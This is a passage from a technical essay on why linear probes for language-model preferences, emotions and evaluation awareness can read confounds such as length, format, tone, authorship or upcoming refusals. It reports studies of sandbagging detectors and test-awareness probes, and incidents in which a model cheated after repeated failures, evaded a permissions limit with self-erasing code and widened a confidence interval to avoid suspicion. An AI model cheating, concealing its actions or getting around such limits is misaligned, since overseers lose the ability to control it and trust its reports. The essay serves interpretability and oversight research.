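The norm baseline is right 43% of the time, so reversing it gives a rule that is right 57% of the time. Whether this difference from chance reflects a real pattern depends on the number of pairs. With 200 pairs, 43% is about two standard errors below chance, which could be luck. With 8,552 pairs, it would be about 13 standard errors below chance.

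A baseline should therefore learn from the training pairs which direction to use. The researcher can fit a small model to the differences in length and norm, then add the probe's score and measure how much accuracy improves on new pairs. The researcher can also test the probe only on pairs whose replies have nearly the same length. For a probe on single tasks, the equivalent baseline predicts utility from the task's length and the activation norm at the readout position.

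### Which model wrote the text

Text can also reveal which model wrote it. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues studied detectors for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. They trained probes on text embeddings to separate deceptive from honest text. The detector caught 89% of the deceptive cases when the evaluation mixed text from different models, but 2% when the deceptive and honest text came from the same model.

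Lin and colleagues also tested the probes on honest text from two different models, and the probes still separated the two with high accuracy. Since none of the text was deceptive, the probes must have been detecting which model wrote it. Another method, which checks whether a model behaves consistently across contexts, did detect deception in this setting, catching 67% of cases with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

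Preference datasets often have the same weakness, because they compare replies from models of different quality. If a stronger model wrote one reply in every pair and raters preferred it 80% of the time, a probe that only recognises that model's style would be right 80% of the time. Researchers can test for this with pairs of replies written by the same model. They can also adapt the honest-versus-honest comparison by giving the probe two preferred replies from different models. If the probe consistently scores one model's replies higher when raters like both equally, it is at least partly responding to which model wrote the reply.

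For tasks, the nearest equivalent of the author is the collection a prompt came from. MATH problems and BailBench requests differ in layout and phrasing as well as in subject, so a probe could predict utilities fairly well just by detecting the collection. Computing the correlation between probe scores and utilities separately within each collection would show whether the probe also predicts differences between tasks from the same collection. A stricter test would compare similar tasks from different collections, such as algebra problems that WildChat users typed and algebra problems from MATH, and check whether tasks with equal utilities get equal scores, as they should.

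### Free text and multiple choice

A probe can rank most pairs of answers in the wrong order on a dataset with a different format. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues released several datasets for deception probes, including free-form role-play dialogues and a multiple-choice sandbagging set. On five Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, probes trained on the role-play set had AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273 on the sandbagging set, so they usually scored deceptive answers lower than honest ones. Reversing the scores would raise the AUROCs to between about 0.73 and 0.84, but nobody could know to do this without labelled examples from the sandbagging set.

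The multiple-choice layout alone can't produce this result. Every answer in the sandbagging set has that layout, so if the probe responds to it, all the scores shift together and their ranking stays the same. Some other feature must accompany deception in the dialogues and honesty in the multiple-choice answers. The format may determine which feature that is. For example, replies can vary a lot in length in a dialogue but hardly at all when the answer is a letter.

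A Llama model with 70 billion parameters had written all of this text, and the five small models only read it. The probes could therefore detect features of deceptive text, or a small model's reaction to it, but not a small model's own intention to deceive. Probes trained and tested on the sandbagging set reached AUROCs of at least 0.99, even for the model with 1 billion parameters, which suggests that the set contains an easy cue.

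The best-controlled study of format concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Researchers usually train probes for this on benchmark questions and ordinary user prompts, which differ in format as well as purpose. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* separates format from purpose by adding user prompts that a language model rewrote as benchmark questions, and informal opening lines from a dialogue test. The table gives the share of prompts that probes at layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B classified as tests.

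| Prompts | Intended purpose | Trained on the usual two sets | Trained on all four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue test | Test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User prompts | Ordinary use | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User prompts rewritten as benchmark questions | Ordinary use | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe classified nearly all of the rewritten user prompts as tests. Length probably doesn't explain this, because the study matched the lengths of the two original sets before training. Formal language doesn't explain it either, because the probe classified almost none of the user prompts as tests when the language model rewrote them in an academic tone without changing their structure.

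Some rewritten prompts included an answer that the language model had filled in during rewriting, and these answers partly hid the effect of format. The usual probe classified 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests before the study corrected this fault, and 94% to 95% afterwards.

Training on all four sets reduced the error on rewritten prompts to 7.2%, which the study interprets as a sign that the probe had learned the purpose of a prompt. This is less convincing than the first result because the prompts used for evaluation came from the same four sets as the training prompts. The probe could have learned to recognise each source, such as the dialogue test or the rewriting model's style. Evaluating it on new sources for both purposes would give stronger evidence. The dialogue lines are also a doubtful example of a test, since the opening remark of a conversation may not look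 like a test to any reader.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) avoids the mismatch in format by building its probe from 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same task and match in style, length and topic, but one presents the task as a user's request and the other as part of a test. This is a better contrast, but some of the test versions mention a benchmark or test. The probe may therefore respond to those words and fail on tests that don't include them.

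The same design would work for preference probes. A researcher could write liked and disliked tasks both as plain requests and as multiple-choice questions, measure the utility of every version, and train the probe on, for example, only liked multiple-choice questions and disliked plain requests. Testing the probe on liked plain requests and disliked multiple-choice questions would then show whether it follows the utilities or the format.

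### When the format changes the label

Format can affect the preferences that the probe learns to predict, as well as the text it reads. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 choose between pairs of tasks, either in free text or by returning one of the two options in a structured format (JSON). These choices are used to rate twelve tasks, with "do nothing" fixed at zero. Tasks that rate above zero in one format also do so in the other, but the size of the ratings can differ considerably, in some cases by more than the measurement uncertainty.

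Part of the difference comes from refusals. In free text, both models often decline to choose between two tasks they dislike, such as denying the Holocaust and sabotaging nuclear plants. The structured format forces an answer, which provides more data about disliked tasks but may impose a ranking the model would not otherwise express. Free text also lets the model reason before it chooses.

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) tested 24 models on choices between values such as truthfulness and privacy. When the models could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends", individual models did so in 48% to 100% of the abstract comparisons. A forced choice would have recorded a preference in each of these cases.

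Adding neutral answer options also changed how well a model's stated ranking of values matched its choices in concrete dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when the model could give neutral answers to the abstract questions but still had to choose in the dilemmas. When neutral answers were available in both, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. Mahajan and colleagues exclude neutral answers before computing the rankings, so the second result partly reflects how few decisive answers remained.

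Some findings hold when the format changes. *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026) had GPT-5.4 play 50 characters in 500 scenarios and choose among three ways of handling emotions at work. When the model instead rated each option from 1 to 5, the pattern was largely the same, with more conscientious characters less inclined to express their real feelings. But this pattern is a comparison between characters, so it would remain even if the new format raised or lowered every character's ratings by the same amount.

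A researcher with utilities from two formats can check which set a probe predicts better. Suppose a probe trained on structured choices correlates at 0.85 with new structured utilities and at 0.60 with free-text ones. If the two sets of utilities correlate with each other at only 0.65, the difference between them could explain most of the drop. If they correlate at 0.95, the probe has probably learned something specific to the structured format.

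### What randomising the order repairs

Gilg and colleagues randomised the order of each pair, so position doesn't systematically raise any task's utility. A model's tendency to choose the first option still adds noise to individual choices, and showing every pair in both orders removes more of this noise than randomising does.

Randomising the order in a test like Kirin's would have exposed the problem but not repaired the evaluator. The evaluator was right on 94.8% of pairs in one order and 19.5% in the other, so its accuracy in random order would be about 57%. The part of its score that depends on content was right on 63.9%. Accuracy in random order is lower because each score still includes the bias towards the first reply, which overrides the content in many pairs. Subtracting the two orders' scores for each pair removes this bias.

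Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, remove a similar offset from the activations. They give the model two items and end the prompt with either "Choice 1" or "Choice 2" as the better one. The activations for the two endings differ partly because the last tokens differ, so the researchers subtract the average activation for each ending before training the probe. This removes any difference that is the same for every pair, but not a position bias that depends on the items. It also needs a balanced dataset, because if the better item always came first, subtracting the averages would remove the preference signal too.

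Averaging a model's choices over both orders creates another problem, because a model that always answers "A" then chooses each option half the time, exactly like a model with no preference. Mazeika and colleagues consider this result correct because, they argue, models often use a fixed letter to express indifference. They also show that utilities fit the choices much better after averaging, but this is weak evidence for their interpretation, because averaging would remove the noise that a position bias adds, whatever causes the bias.

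*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) finds that position bias mainly affects choices between options with similar utilities, which provides some support for the indifference view. But a constant bias towards the first option would also produce this pattern. In the formula that relates utilities to choice probabilities, a bias of 0.5 raises the chance of choosing the first option from 50% to 69% when the two are equally good, but only from 98% to 99% when the first is better by 2.

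Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave nine models 18 dilemmas, each 40 times, and switched the labels on the two options for half of the trials. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" in all 20 trials with each labelling. It therefore chose each option 50% of the time, which looks neutral but is hard to explain as indifference. DeepSeek-V4-Flash mostly gave the same letter under both labellings on all 18 dilemmas. With reasoning enabled, it did so on only 22% of them and otherwise chose by content. The same model can therefore look neutral or opinionated about the same dilemmas depending on whether reasoning is enabled. Won and colleagues don't consider the answers with reasoning to be the model's true values, but they do show that its neutral results without reasoning were not reliable evidence of indifference.

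Their remedy is to record, for each pair, whether the most common letter stays the same when the labels switch, and to report how often this happens alongside the averaged choices. With 20 trials per labelling, a model that answers at random would still appear locked to a letter on about 34% of dilemmas. Opus 4.8 was locked on 11 of 18 in its usual client, clearly more than that, while Claude Sonnet 5's 9 of 18 could be chance.

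When a model locks onto one answer letter, the utilities that a preference probe learns to predict move closer together. Suppose two tasks differ in utility by 2, so the model should choose the better one about 98% of the time. If it ignores the content and gives a fixed letter in half of the trials, the averaged choice rate falls to about 74%, and the fitted gap shrinks to about 0.64. A probe's correlation would not fall if all gaps shrank by the same proportion. But if the model gives a fixed letter mainly when tasks are long, long tasks will have utilities near the middle of the scale, and a probe could use length to predict those utilities.

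If the first option is always labelled "A", switching the order of the options also can't distinguish a preference for the first position from a preference for the letter. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) deals with this by randomising both the order of the options and their labels.

Shuffling the order of the options does not remove features of the options themselves, such as their length. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, notes that the second option in its items is on average longer and more cautiously worded than the first. If researchers randomise the order, the longer option appears equally often in both positions, but a model that favours short answers will still choose the shorter one. This will appear in the fitted utilities as a preference between cultural values.

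## Probes that read sentiment or emotional tone

Randomising the order of two tasks doesn't control for their tone. People usually ask for a wedding speech cheerfully and for help with revenge bitterly, and most models prefer to write the speech. A probe that reads only how cheerful a request is will therefore often predict the model's choices.

Researchers also build probes specifically for emotion and compare the readings with a model's preferences. These readings can also reflect features of the text instead of the model's preferences, because the probes aren't trained on the model's choices.

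### How researchers make an emotion vector

The usual method starts from two sets of texts with different tones. The researcher averages the model's activations over each set and subtracts one average from the other:

v = average activation on cheerful texts − average activation on gloomy texts

The probe's reading for a new text is vᵀx, where x is the text's activation vector. The vector v includes every average difference between the two sets, whether or not it relates to emotion.

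Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, made a vector for each of 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories, 12 on each of 100 topics, in which a character feels that emotion. The researchers averaged the residual stream over each story from the 50th token onwards, averaged the results over all the stories for that emotion, and subtracted the mean across all emotions. Unrelated features sometimes affected the readings, so they also removed the directions along which emotionally neutral transcripts vary most.

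The stories for each emotion cover the same 100 topics, so the subtraction should mostly cancel topic, but it doesn't cancel what happens in the stories. Desperate characters tend to be short of time, money or options, and calm ones tend not to be, so the "desperate" vector may partly encode being short of options.

### Whose mood the probe reads

The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one prompt, a user reports feeling great after taking the painkiller Tylenol and asks for more. When the dose changes from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams and the rest of the prompt stays the same, the "terrified" vector becomes more active in the later layers. The vector tracks how dangerous the situation is, not the mood of the text or the user.

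The vectors respond to the emotions of users and fictional characters as well as those of the assistant. If a text mentions a calm person and an angry one, a later reference to either person reactivates the matching vector.

Whose emotion a probe reads depends partly on the token position where the reading is taken. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages in which the user's feelings differ from those a good reply would express. Readings at the end of the message had a correlation of only 0.11 with readings at the colon just before the reply. The colon readings predicted the reply's emotional content better, with a correlation of 0.87 compared with 0.59 for the end of the message. Moving the probe by a few tokens can therefore switch it from reading the user's mood to reading the mood of the upcoming reply.

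The same researchers also looked for a more lasting emotional state, but the probe they trained had a misleading score. They trained it on invented dialogues in which a character shows an emotion, hides it or talks about something else. On held-out dialogues where the character hid the emotion, the probe picked the right one of 15 emotions 76% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. But the passages in ordinary documents that activated it most had little emotional content. The researchers suspect that it had learned quirks of the training dialogues, which the held-out dialogues would have shared.

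### Emotion readings and task preferences in Claude models

Sofroniew and colleagues compared their vectors with Sonnet 4.5's choices between 64 activities. They summarised the choices as Elo ratings, a scoring system from chess that serves the same purpose as utilities. The "blissful" vector's activation on the words describing an activity correlated with that activity's rating at 0.71, and the "hostile" vector's activation correlated at −0.74.

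Tone alone could produce much of these correlations between positive emotion and preference. The activities ranged from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people, so pleasant descriptions and high ratings went together. Adding the "blissful" vector to an activity's tokens also raised its rating, which shows that the direction influences choice but doesn't establish what it encodes.

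Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports a similar comparison on a more varied set of 3,600 tasks. Most resemble real requests, but 430 are unusual, such as harmful requests and tasks that let the model explore a subject of its choice. Four Claude models were given two tasks at a time and completed the one they preferred. The researchers then gave each model every task separately and took the emotion readings at the last token before the reply.

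Psychologists often describe emotions by their valence (how pleasant they are) and their arousal (how intense they are). In all four models, arousal readings correlated with task ratings, with correlations from +0.35 to +0.43. The correlations for valence ranged from −0.14 to +0.22, so valence accounts for at most about 5% of the variation in any model's ratings.

The correlations between individual emotions and preference are even stronger evidence against the idea that models simply feel good about tasks they like. For Claude Opus 4.6, "enraged" and "surprised" tied for the strongest positive correlation, at +0.44. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, "compassionate" had the strongest negative one, at −0.57. Anthropic concludes that the models represent "heightened engagement on preferred tasks, but not necessarily positive affect", probably because many preferred tasks involve hard problems or people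 in trouble. For example, one of Mythos Preview's favourite tasks came from a pet owner frightened by a dog's blood tests.

Anthropic cites this analysis in support of the model's self-reports, using valence as its example, but the detailed figures give much stronger support for arousal than for valence.

Even "engagement" may be too generous. Difficulty was one of the strongest predictors of the models' preferences, and Mythos Preview's preferences followed it most closely. A hard or unusual task might raise the arousal reading simply because stories about awe and alarm also involve hard or unusual things. A partial correlation could test this by estimating how arousal a and preference p are related among tasks of equal difficulty d:

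r(a, p given d) = (r_ap − r_ad × r_pd) / √((1 − r_ad²)(1 − r_pd²))

If arousal correlated with difficulty at 0.60, and difficulty with preference at 0.50, then controlling for difficulty would reduce the correlation between arousal and preference from 0.40 to about 0.14. The 0.60 and 0.50 are invented, but Anthropic had a language model rate every task for difficulty and urgency, so the real partial correlation can be calculated without new data.

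Two further results suggest that emotion vectors describe the tasks rather than the model's preferences. Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature that is active on intellectual tasks with several components. This feature correlated with Mythos Preview's task ratings at 0.47, close to the 0.50 of the best emotion vector, and it most resembled the vectors for "stimulated" and "inspired". When the researchers instead asked the model which task would be most helpful, "desperate" became the emotion most correlated with the ranking, at +0.48, probably because desperate users need help more.

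Anthropic also ran one fairly direct test of tone by rewriting 90 questions, about the model's own circumstances rather than tasks, to sound more positive. In one example in the card, the valence reading was higher while the model read the positive version, but not at the token that opens the reply. Across the set, sadness at the last token before the reply fell from 0.014 to 0.007, a small drop compared with the 0.043 for messages from distressed users. Taking the reading late in the prompt therefore seems to remove much of the effect of cheerful wording, but not the tone of the coming reply, which may have been similar for both versions.

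### Emotions or situations

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, sets out two hypotheses that each fit most of these results. The first is that the model has internal states that work somewhat like emotions and drive its behaviour. The second is that it represents the structure of its situation, such as how many options remain, whether anyone is watching and whether it can undo an action. Writers describe such situations in emotional language, so a vector made from emotional stories will pick up part of this structure and miss the rest.

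When Mythos Preview repeatedly failed at a task, the "desperate" probe's reading rose with each failure and fell when the model found a way to cheat. The model could have been relieved, or it could simply have gone from representing a situation with no way out to representing one with a way out.

Peiris prefers the second hypothesis. One argument is that "hopeful" and "satisfied" readings rose in one episode as the model presented an incorrect proof. This seems weak, since people also feel satisfied with proofs that turn out to be wrong. A better argument comes from experiments on Sonnet 4.5. Strengthening "desperate" made the model cheat more without making its text sound desperate, while suppressing "calm" made it cheat more and sound agitated. If the emotion drove the cheating, one might expect it to show in the text both times, though desperate people can also keep their composure.

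*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) uses neuroscience to argue against the first hypothesis. According to the paper, human emotions have variable neural signatures and reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation. Claude's vectors are more uniform, and they change the output without reorganising these processes.

Peiris proposes running the emotion probes on the transcripts of two episodes in which Mythos Preview hid what it had done. In one, it got around a permissions limit with code that erased itself. In the other, it widened a confidence interval to make its answer look less suspicious. Anthropic reports that sparse autoencoder features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active in these episodes, but reports no emotion readings. If the emotion readings stay flat while the concealment features are strongly active, the emotion vectors miss something that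 matters for safety. If the two rise and fall together, Peiris would count that in favour of the emotion hypothesis.

A flat reading would be more informative than a strong one. Human stories about hiding a misdeed are full of fear and guilt, so a strong reading could also come from projecting the situation onto emotional words. A second proposal, which may separate the hypotheses better, is to run the autoencoder on the episodes of repeated failure and check whether features for cheating become active before the "desperate" reading rises. If they do, desperation is unlikely to have started the process.

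A probe that reads "few options remain" is reading a descriptive feature, by Gilg and colleagues' definition, rather than a preference. Reading a functional emotion would not be reading a preference either, because a model might choose a difficult task that then makes it "desperate".

### True and false statements

The preference vector that Gilg and colleagues trained on task choices also separates true statements from false ones, although its training labels were unrelated to truth. They tested it on 500 true and 500 false commonsense claims that both models had judged correctly all three times. They presented each claim either as something the user asked the model to say or as the model's own answer to a question.

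The difference between the average scores of true and false statements, divided by the standard deviation within the groups (Cohen's d), was about 1.9 for Gemma and 1.27 for Qwen. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a random true statement outscores a random false one about 91% of the time on Gemma and 82% on Qwen.

Although the model isn't choosing between tasks here, the probe could still be reading an ordinary preference. A request to say something false is a task, and a model trained to be honest may well dislike it. Researchers could check this by letting the model choose which of two statements to say and fitting utilities to the choices. The probe might instead read a general axis of good and bad, with true statements at the good end, or something like agreement or correctness that usually correlates with preference.

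A persona prompt that makes Gemma a compulsive liar reverses the result, taking d from 1.9 to −1.84. This reversal on truth is much weaker evidence of an evaluative state than it first appears. The facts haven't changed, which seems to favour preference over truth as the explanation, but the text-encoder baseline, which makes no choices, also reverses its ranking of true and false statements when the prompt demands lies. The encoder may be combining the instruction with what it encodes about the statement.

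Tone is easier to rule out, because it is simple to write statements that are true but grim ("The plague killed millions of Europeans") or false but cheerful ("Every lottery ticket wins a prize"). If the probe still scores the true statements higher, it isn't just reading tone.

### Two candidates for a general axis

In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) argue that "good" and "true" share a direction in a model's activations. They asked Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B to support or oppose statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option." They then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the activations just before the answer varied most. This direction accounted for 26.3% of the variance, and positions along it correlated with the model's decisions at 0.892.

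Next, they built a word axis from judgements of whether words are positive or negative, and a truth axis from judgements of whether one letter comes before another in the alphabet. Readings along the original direction correlated with the word axis at 0.964 on the charged words, and with the truth axis at 0.995 on the alphabet statements. They call the shared direction the Valence-Assent Axis, where "assent" means that the model endorses a claim.

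Correlations this high are less decisive than they look, because the items fall into two groups. If two axes each separate true from false statements by six standard deviations, their readings will correlate at 0.9 overall even if they are unrelated within each group. The correlation mostly shows that both axes separate the same groups, which they can do for different reasons.

All three tasks also end in a verdict ("support", "positive" or "right"), and the readings come from the position just before the model gives it. The axis could therefore encode an upcoming "yes". Lu and colleagues partly accept this. In smaller models, the axis matched the model's own answers better than it matched the truth, and they expect it to have little influence when the model doesn't have to take a stance. Gilg and colleagues' probe reads prompts that don't ask for a verdict, so an upcoming "yes" can't fully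 explain their result.

In *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) took more care to keep tone out of the training data. They trained language models to move through a maze of emoji chosen to have no emotional associations, rewarding some tiles and punishing others. They built one vector from the activations on rewarded paths and another from those on punished paths. The results held when they changed which emoji earned the reward, so a slight preference for one emoji can't explain them.

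The two vectors point in nearly opposite directions. The punishment vector promotes words about failure and impossibility and aligns with negative emotion concepts, even though no emotional text was used to build it. Strengthening it made the models describe themselves more negatively, refuse more, express more uncertainty and keep going back over their reasoning. The vectors also worked in copies of the models that had never seen the maze. Han and colleagues conclude that training draws on an existing axis of "functional welfare", but they do not claim that the models experience anything. By functional welfare they mean an estimate of how well the system is doing relative to its goals.

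Overlap with this axis may be the best available explanation of why a preference probe would separate true statements from false ones. The axis also tracks whether models answer maths and general-knowledge questions correctly, even among answers given with similar confidence. If stating a falsehood counts as going wrong for an assistant, a probe that overlaps with the axis will score false statements lower.

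Doing well during a task is different from preferring it. A model that likes hard maths but is failing at a problem should have a high preference reading and a low welfare reading. A model can also assent to the statement that smoking causes cancer without wanting to write about it. Researchers could build preference, assent and welfare directions in one model, remove the assent and welfare directions from the activations, and retrain the preference probe. If the retrained probe's correlation with utilities fell sharply on new topics, the original probe had probably been reading assent or welfare.

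### Crossing tone with preference

The simplest way to test whether a preference probe reads tone is to run it on tasks where tone and preference don't match. This requires four groups of tasks. The scores below are invented averages for one probe, and the model's utilities are +1 for every liked task and −1 for every avoided one.

| Tone | Model likes the task | Model avoids the task |
|---|---|---|
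| Cheerful | A funny birthday poem: 1.2 | Alphabetising 200 party greetings: −0.2 |
| Bleak | A story about a lighthouse keeper's last winter: 0.4 | Alphabetising 200 causes of death: −1.0 |

The preference effect is the average score of the liked tasks minus that of the avoided ones, 0.8 − (−0.6) = 1.4. The tone effect is the average score of the cheerful tasks minus that of the bleak ones, 0.5 − (−0.3) = 0.8. This probe reads some of each, since a probe that read only preference would have a preference effect of 2 and a tone effect of 0, and one that read only tone would have the reverse.

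An ordinary task pool would make a probe that reads tone look like one that reads preference. Suppose 45% of tasks are cheerful and liked, 45% are bleak and avoided, 5% are cheerful and avoided, and 5% are bleak and liked. A probe that reads only tone would then predict preference correctly for 90% of tasks.

| Probe | Correlation with utility, ordinary pool | Correlation with utility, four equal groups |
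|---|---|---|
| Reads only tone | 0.80 | 0 |
| Reads both, as above | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Reads only preference | 1 | 1 |

The tone probe is easy to detect once the groups are equal. The mixed probe still has a correlation of 0.87, which most researchers would be happy to report, so they should also report the two effects.

Equal group sizes also keep tone and preference uncorrelated. If the two were correlated, a regression would attribute to tone some of the preference that the measured utilities miss because of noise. The test can be fairly small. With 100 tasks in each group and a standard deviation of 0.75 within groups, the standard error of each effect is 0.075, so a tone effect of 0.8 would be easy to detect.

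Many of the tasks that models avoid most are harmful, so if the avoided groups contained only harmful requests, a probe that merely detects harm would pass the test. The table uses tedious tasks instead, because Mythos Preview, at least, tends to avoid simple, well-defined work. The researcher has to measure the tasks' utilities rather than assume them, and whoever rates the tone shouldn't know those utilities.

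"Tone" can also refer to either the request or the reply it asks for. "Hi! I'd love a really sad story!" is a cheerful request for a bleak reply, and a probe at the end of the prompt might read either tone. A paraphrase test can separate the two by wording each request both cheerfully and bleakly while asking for the same work.

For Claude models, emotional intensity may be a bigger confound than cheerfulness, because their preferences followed arousal much more closely than valence. The same design can cross arousal with preference by including quiet tasks that the model likes, such as writing a meditation on moss, and urgent ones that it avoids, such as a frantic plea for help with sabotaging a rival. Again, some of the avoided tasks should be harmless.

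## Probes that read what the model is about to say

A cheerful request usually gets a cheerful reply, so a probe that seems to read the tone of the request may be reading the tone of the coming reply. Sofroniew and colleagues found signs of this in Claude, where probe readings taken just before the reply predicted its emotional content better than readings taken at the end of the user's message did. A preference probe could similarly pick up any property of the coming reply that correlates with preference, such as whether the model will refuse, which option it will name or what number it will give.

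### How the end of a prompt encodes the reply

A language model predicts each token from the vector at the token before it. At the last token of the prompt, the final layer's vector x therefore determines the probabilities for the first word of the reply. To compute them, the model multiplies x by a fixed list of weights u for every token in its vocabulary. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the odds between two openings such as "Sorry" and "Sure" are

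log [P(Sorry) / P(Sure)] = (u_Sorry − u_Sure)ᵀx

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the entries of x, which is what a linear probe computes. If a model's refusals always begin with "Sorry", a linear probe at this token and layer can therefore read the odds of a refusal perfectly, whatever else the vector contains.

Preference probes usually read middle layers, where the model's next-token prediction is only partly formed. Gilg and colleagues also read Gemma at the token that closes the user's turn, a few tokens before the reply begins. The next token at that point is part of the chat layout, so the vector doesn't have to encode the reply's first word. But the model can use it when processing later tokens, which makes the vector a convenient place to store a summary of what to do next. The researchers used held-out data to choose the token and layer for each model. If information about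 the coming reply helps predict utilities, choosing the position that predicts best will favour positions that contain that information.

A probe could correlate fairly well with utility just by detecting that the model is about to refuse. Suppose a model refuses a tenth of the tasks in a pool, the refused tasks average 2.5 lower in utility than the rest, and the standard deviation within each group is 0.75. A probe that detects only refusals would then have a correlation of 0.71 with utility. But it would get only about 59% of pairs right, because in most pairs the model would do both tasks. No yes-or-no feature can get more than 75% of random pairs right, even if it splits the pool in half. Gilg's first Gemma probe got 77%, so it can't have been reading only a binary refusal signal. It could still have been reading a graded signal, such as the probability of a refusal or the length of the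 reply.

### An objection to Gilg's probe

A reader commenting on Gilg's first report suggested that selecting a task might be no different for a model from producing any other text. The probe might then detect what is likely to appear in the answer rather than an evaluation. The reader proposed asking the model to select one of two statements about Abraham Lincoln, one of them false, and checking whether the method predicted these selections as well as it predicted choices between tasks.

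Gilg replied that the probe can't be reading a choice, because its activations come from a prompt that contains a single task. This answers part of the objection. If the probe had read the choice prompt just before the model named an option, it could have predicted the choice from the option label alone, even when the choice came from a habit of picking the first option. Gilg's probe can't do this, because a single-task prompt has no option labels.

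But even a single task is a prompt that asks the model to carry it out, as Gilg noted in the same exchange. At the end of the prompt, the model is about to comply or refuse, and its activations probably encode which. They may also encode what the reply will look like if the model complies. According to Gilg and colleagues, the three tasks that Gemma most preferred in its ordinary assistant role were a storytelling introduction, a creative analogy and a comic story set in the world of the television series *Outlander*. A probe that detected when the model was about to write creatively would score all three highly.

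Some of their later tests are harder to explain this way, because the reply is already in the text. They took the matched harmful and harmless requests they had also used to test the text encoder, wrote a compliant response to each into the model's turn, and read the probe at the end of that response. On Gemma, the harmless versions scored 4.52 higher on average, in the probe's own units. The model has already complied in both cases and the user speaks next, so the probe can't be predicting whether the model will comply. It could still be reading a signal that formed when the model processed the request and would normally have led to a refusal. It could also be reading harmfulness, which is a different confound.

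### Harmfulness and refusal

Harmfulness and refusal usually occur together, but a model sometimes refuses a harmless request or carries out a harmful one. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used these mistakes to separate the two in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They had noticed that models refuse far fewer harmful requests when the chat-template tokens after the request are missing, which suggests that the decision to refuse sometimes forms at those tokens. They therefore compared the last token of the request with the last token of the whole prompt.

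At each position, they found two clusters of activations, one for harmful requests that the model refused and one for harmless requests that it accepted. Then they checked which cluster the model's mistakes were closer to, both the harmful requests it accepted and the harmless requests it refused.

| Request | Closer cluster at the end of the request | Closer cluster at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
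| Harmful, but the model accepts | Harmful and refused | Harmless and accepted |
| Harmless, but the model refuses | Harmless and accepted | Harmful and refused |

Activations group by harmfulness at the end of the request, then by what the model is about to do a few tokens later. Zhao and colleagues point out that the later activations may still group by harmfulness as the model judges it, because the model may have misjudged how harmful some requests are.

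To rule this out, they built a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. Adding either one to the activations for a harmless request makes the model refuse, so refusals alone can't be used to distinguish the two directions. They therefore asked the model "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and had it reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise, so that the usual word for accepting a request meant it was harmful and the usual word for refusing meant it was harmless.

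Zhao and colleagues ask a model whether a request is harmful. For a request about making a cake, the model answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changes this to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction leaves it at "No". For a request about making a bomb, the model answers "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction changes this to "No". If the refusal direction encoded harm, adding it should have made the model more certain that the bomb request was harmful. Instead, the model switched to "No", which sounds like a refusal but is the wrong answer.

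The two directions had a cosine of only about 0.1 in Llama 2, an older open-weight model from Meta, so they overlap only slightly.

The token that closes the user's turn comes after the request, in the part of the prompt where Zhao and colleagues find refusal. They also compared neighbouring tokens, and both kinds of mistake clustered by harmfulness in every model only at the last token of the request. So a preference probe that reads a few tokens later may be picking up the coming refusal, even if its designers were mainly worried about harm.

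The other problem is with the test that leaves one topic out. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions may differ between kinds of risk, while the refusal direction is more consistent. A probe that reads refusal should therefore carry over easily from requests about weapons to requests about fraud, so success on a held-out harmful topic is weak evidence that a probe reads an evaluation.

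Gilg and colleagues distinguish their preference vector from a refusal direction by noting that pushing activations against the vector doesn't always produce a refusal. That suggests the two aren't identical, but a vector that mixed refusal with other things would behave the same way. Scores on tasks that the model never refuses would be more informative. Most of their 14 topics, such as maths and fiction, should prompt few refusals, and their first Gemma probe ranked tasks within unfamiliar topics to some extent. A refusal detector could not rank tasks that give the model nothing to refuse.

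### Before and after a rating question

Researchers often compare a probe's reading with a number that the model gives when asked about itself. Martorell and Bianchi (2026) show in *Don't Ask* that the result depends on when researchers read the probe. They studied eight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with between 1 and 27 billion parameters. Each model held 100 ten-turn conversations with a user simulated by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sixty of the topics were everyday, such as planning a cheap move to a new city, and the other forty were meant to bring out a particular state.

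For each model, the researchers built four probes, which they call wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. To make the wellbeing probe, they had the model answer neutral questions, first while instructed to be happy and then while instructed to be sad, and took the difference between the average activations, adjusted for how much each entry varies. They checked the probes in two ways that didn't involve ratings. Pushing activations along each probe changed the model's replies enough for another model to identify the happier or more focused one between 63% and 97% of the time. Replies written under an instruction such as "respond in the happiest way possible" also scored higher on the probe than replies written under the opposite instruction, and the difference was clear in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and concept.

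After every turn, they asked the model to rate its state from 0 to 9 and to output only the number. They deleted the question and answer before the conversation continued, so no rating could affect a later one. Instead of sampling a digit, they calculated the average digit the model would give,

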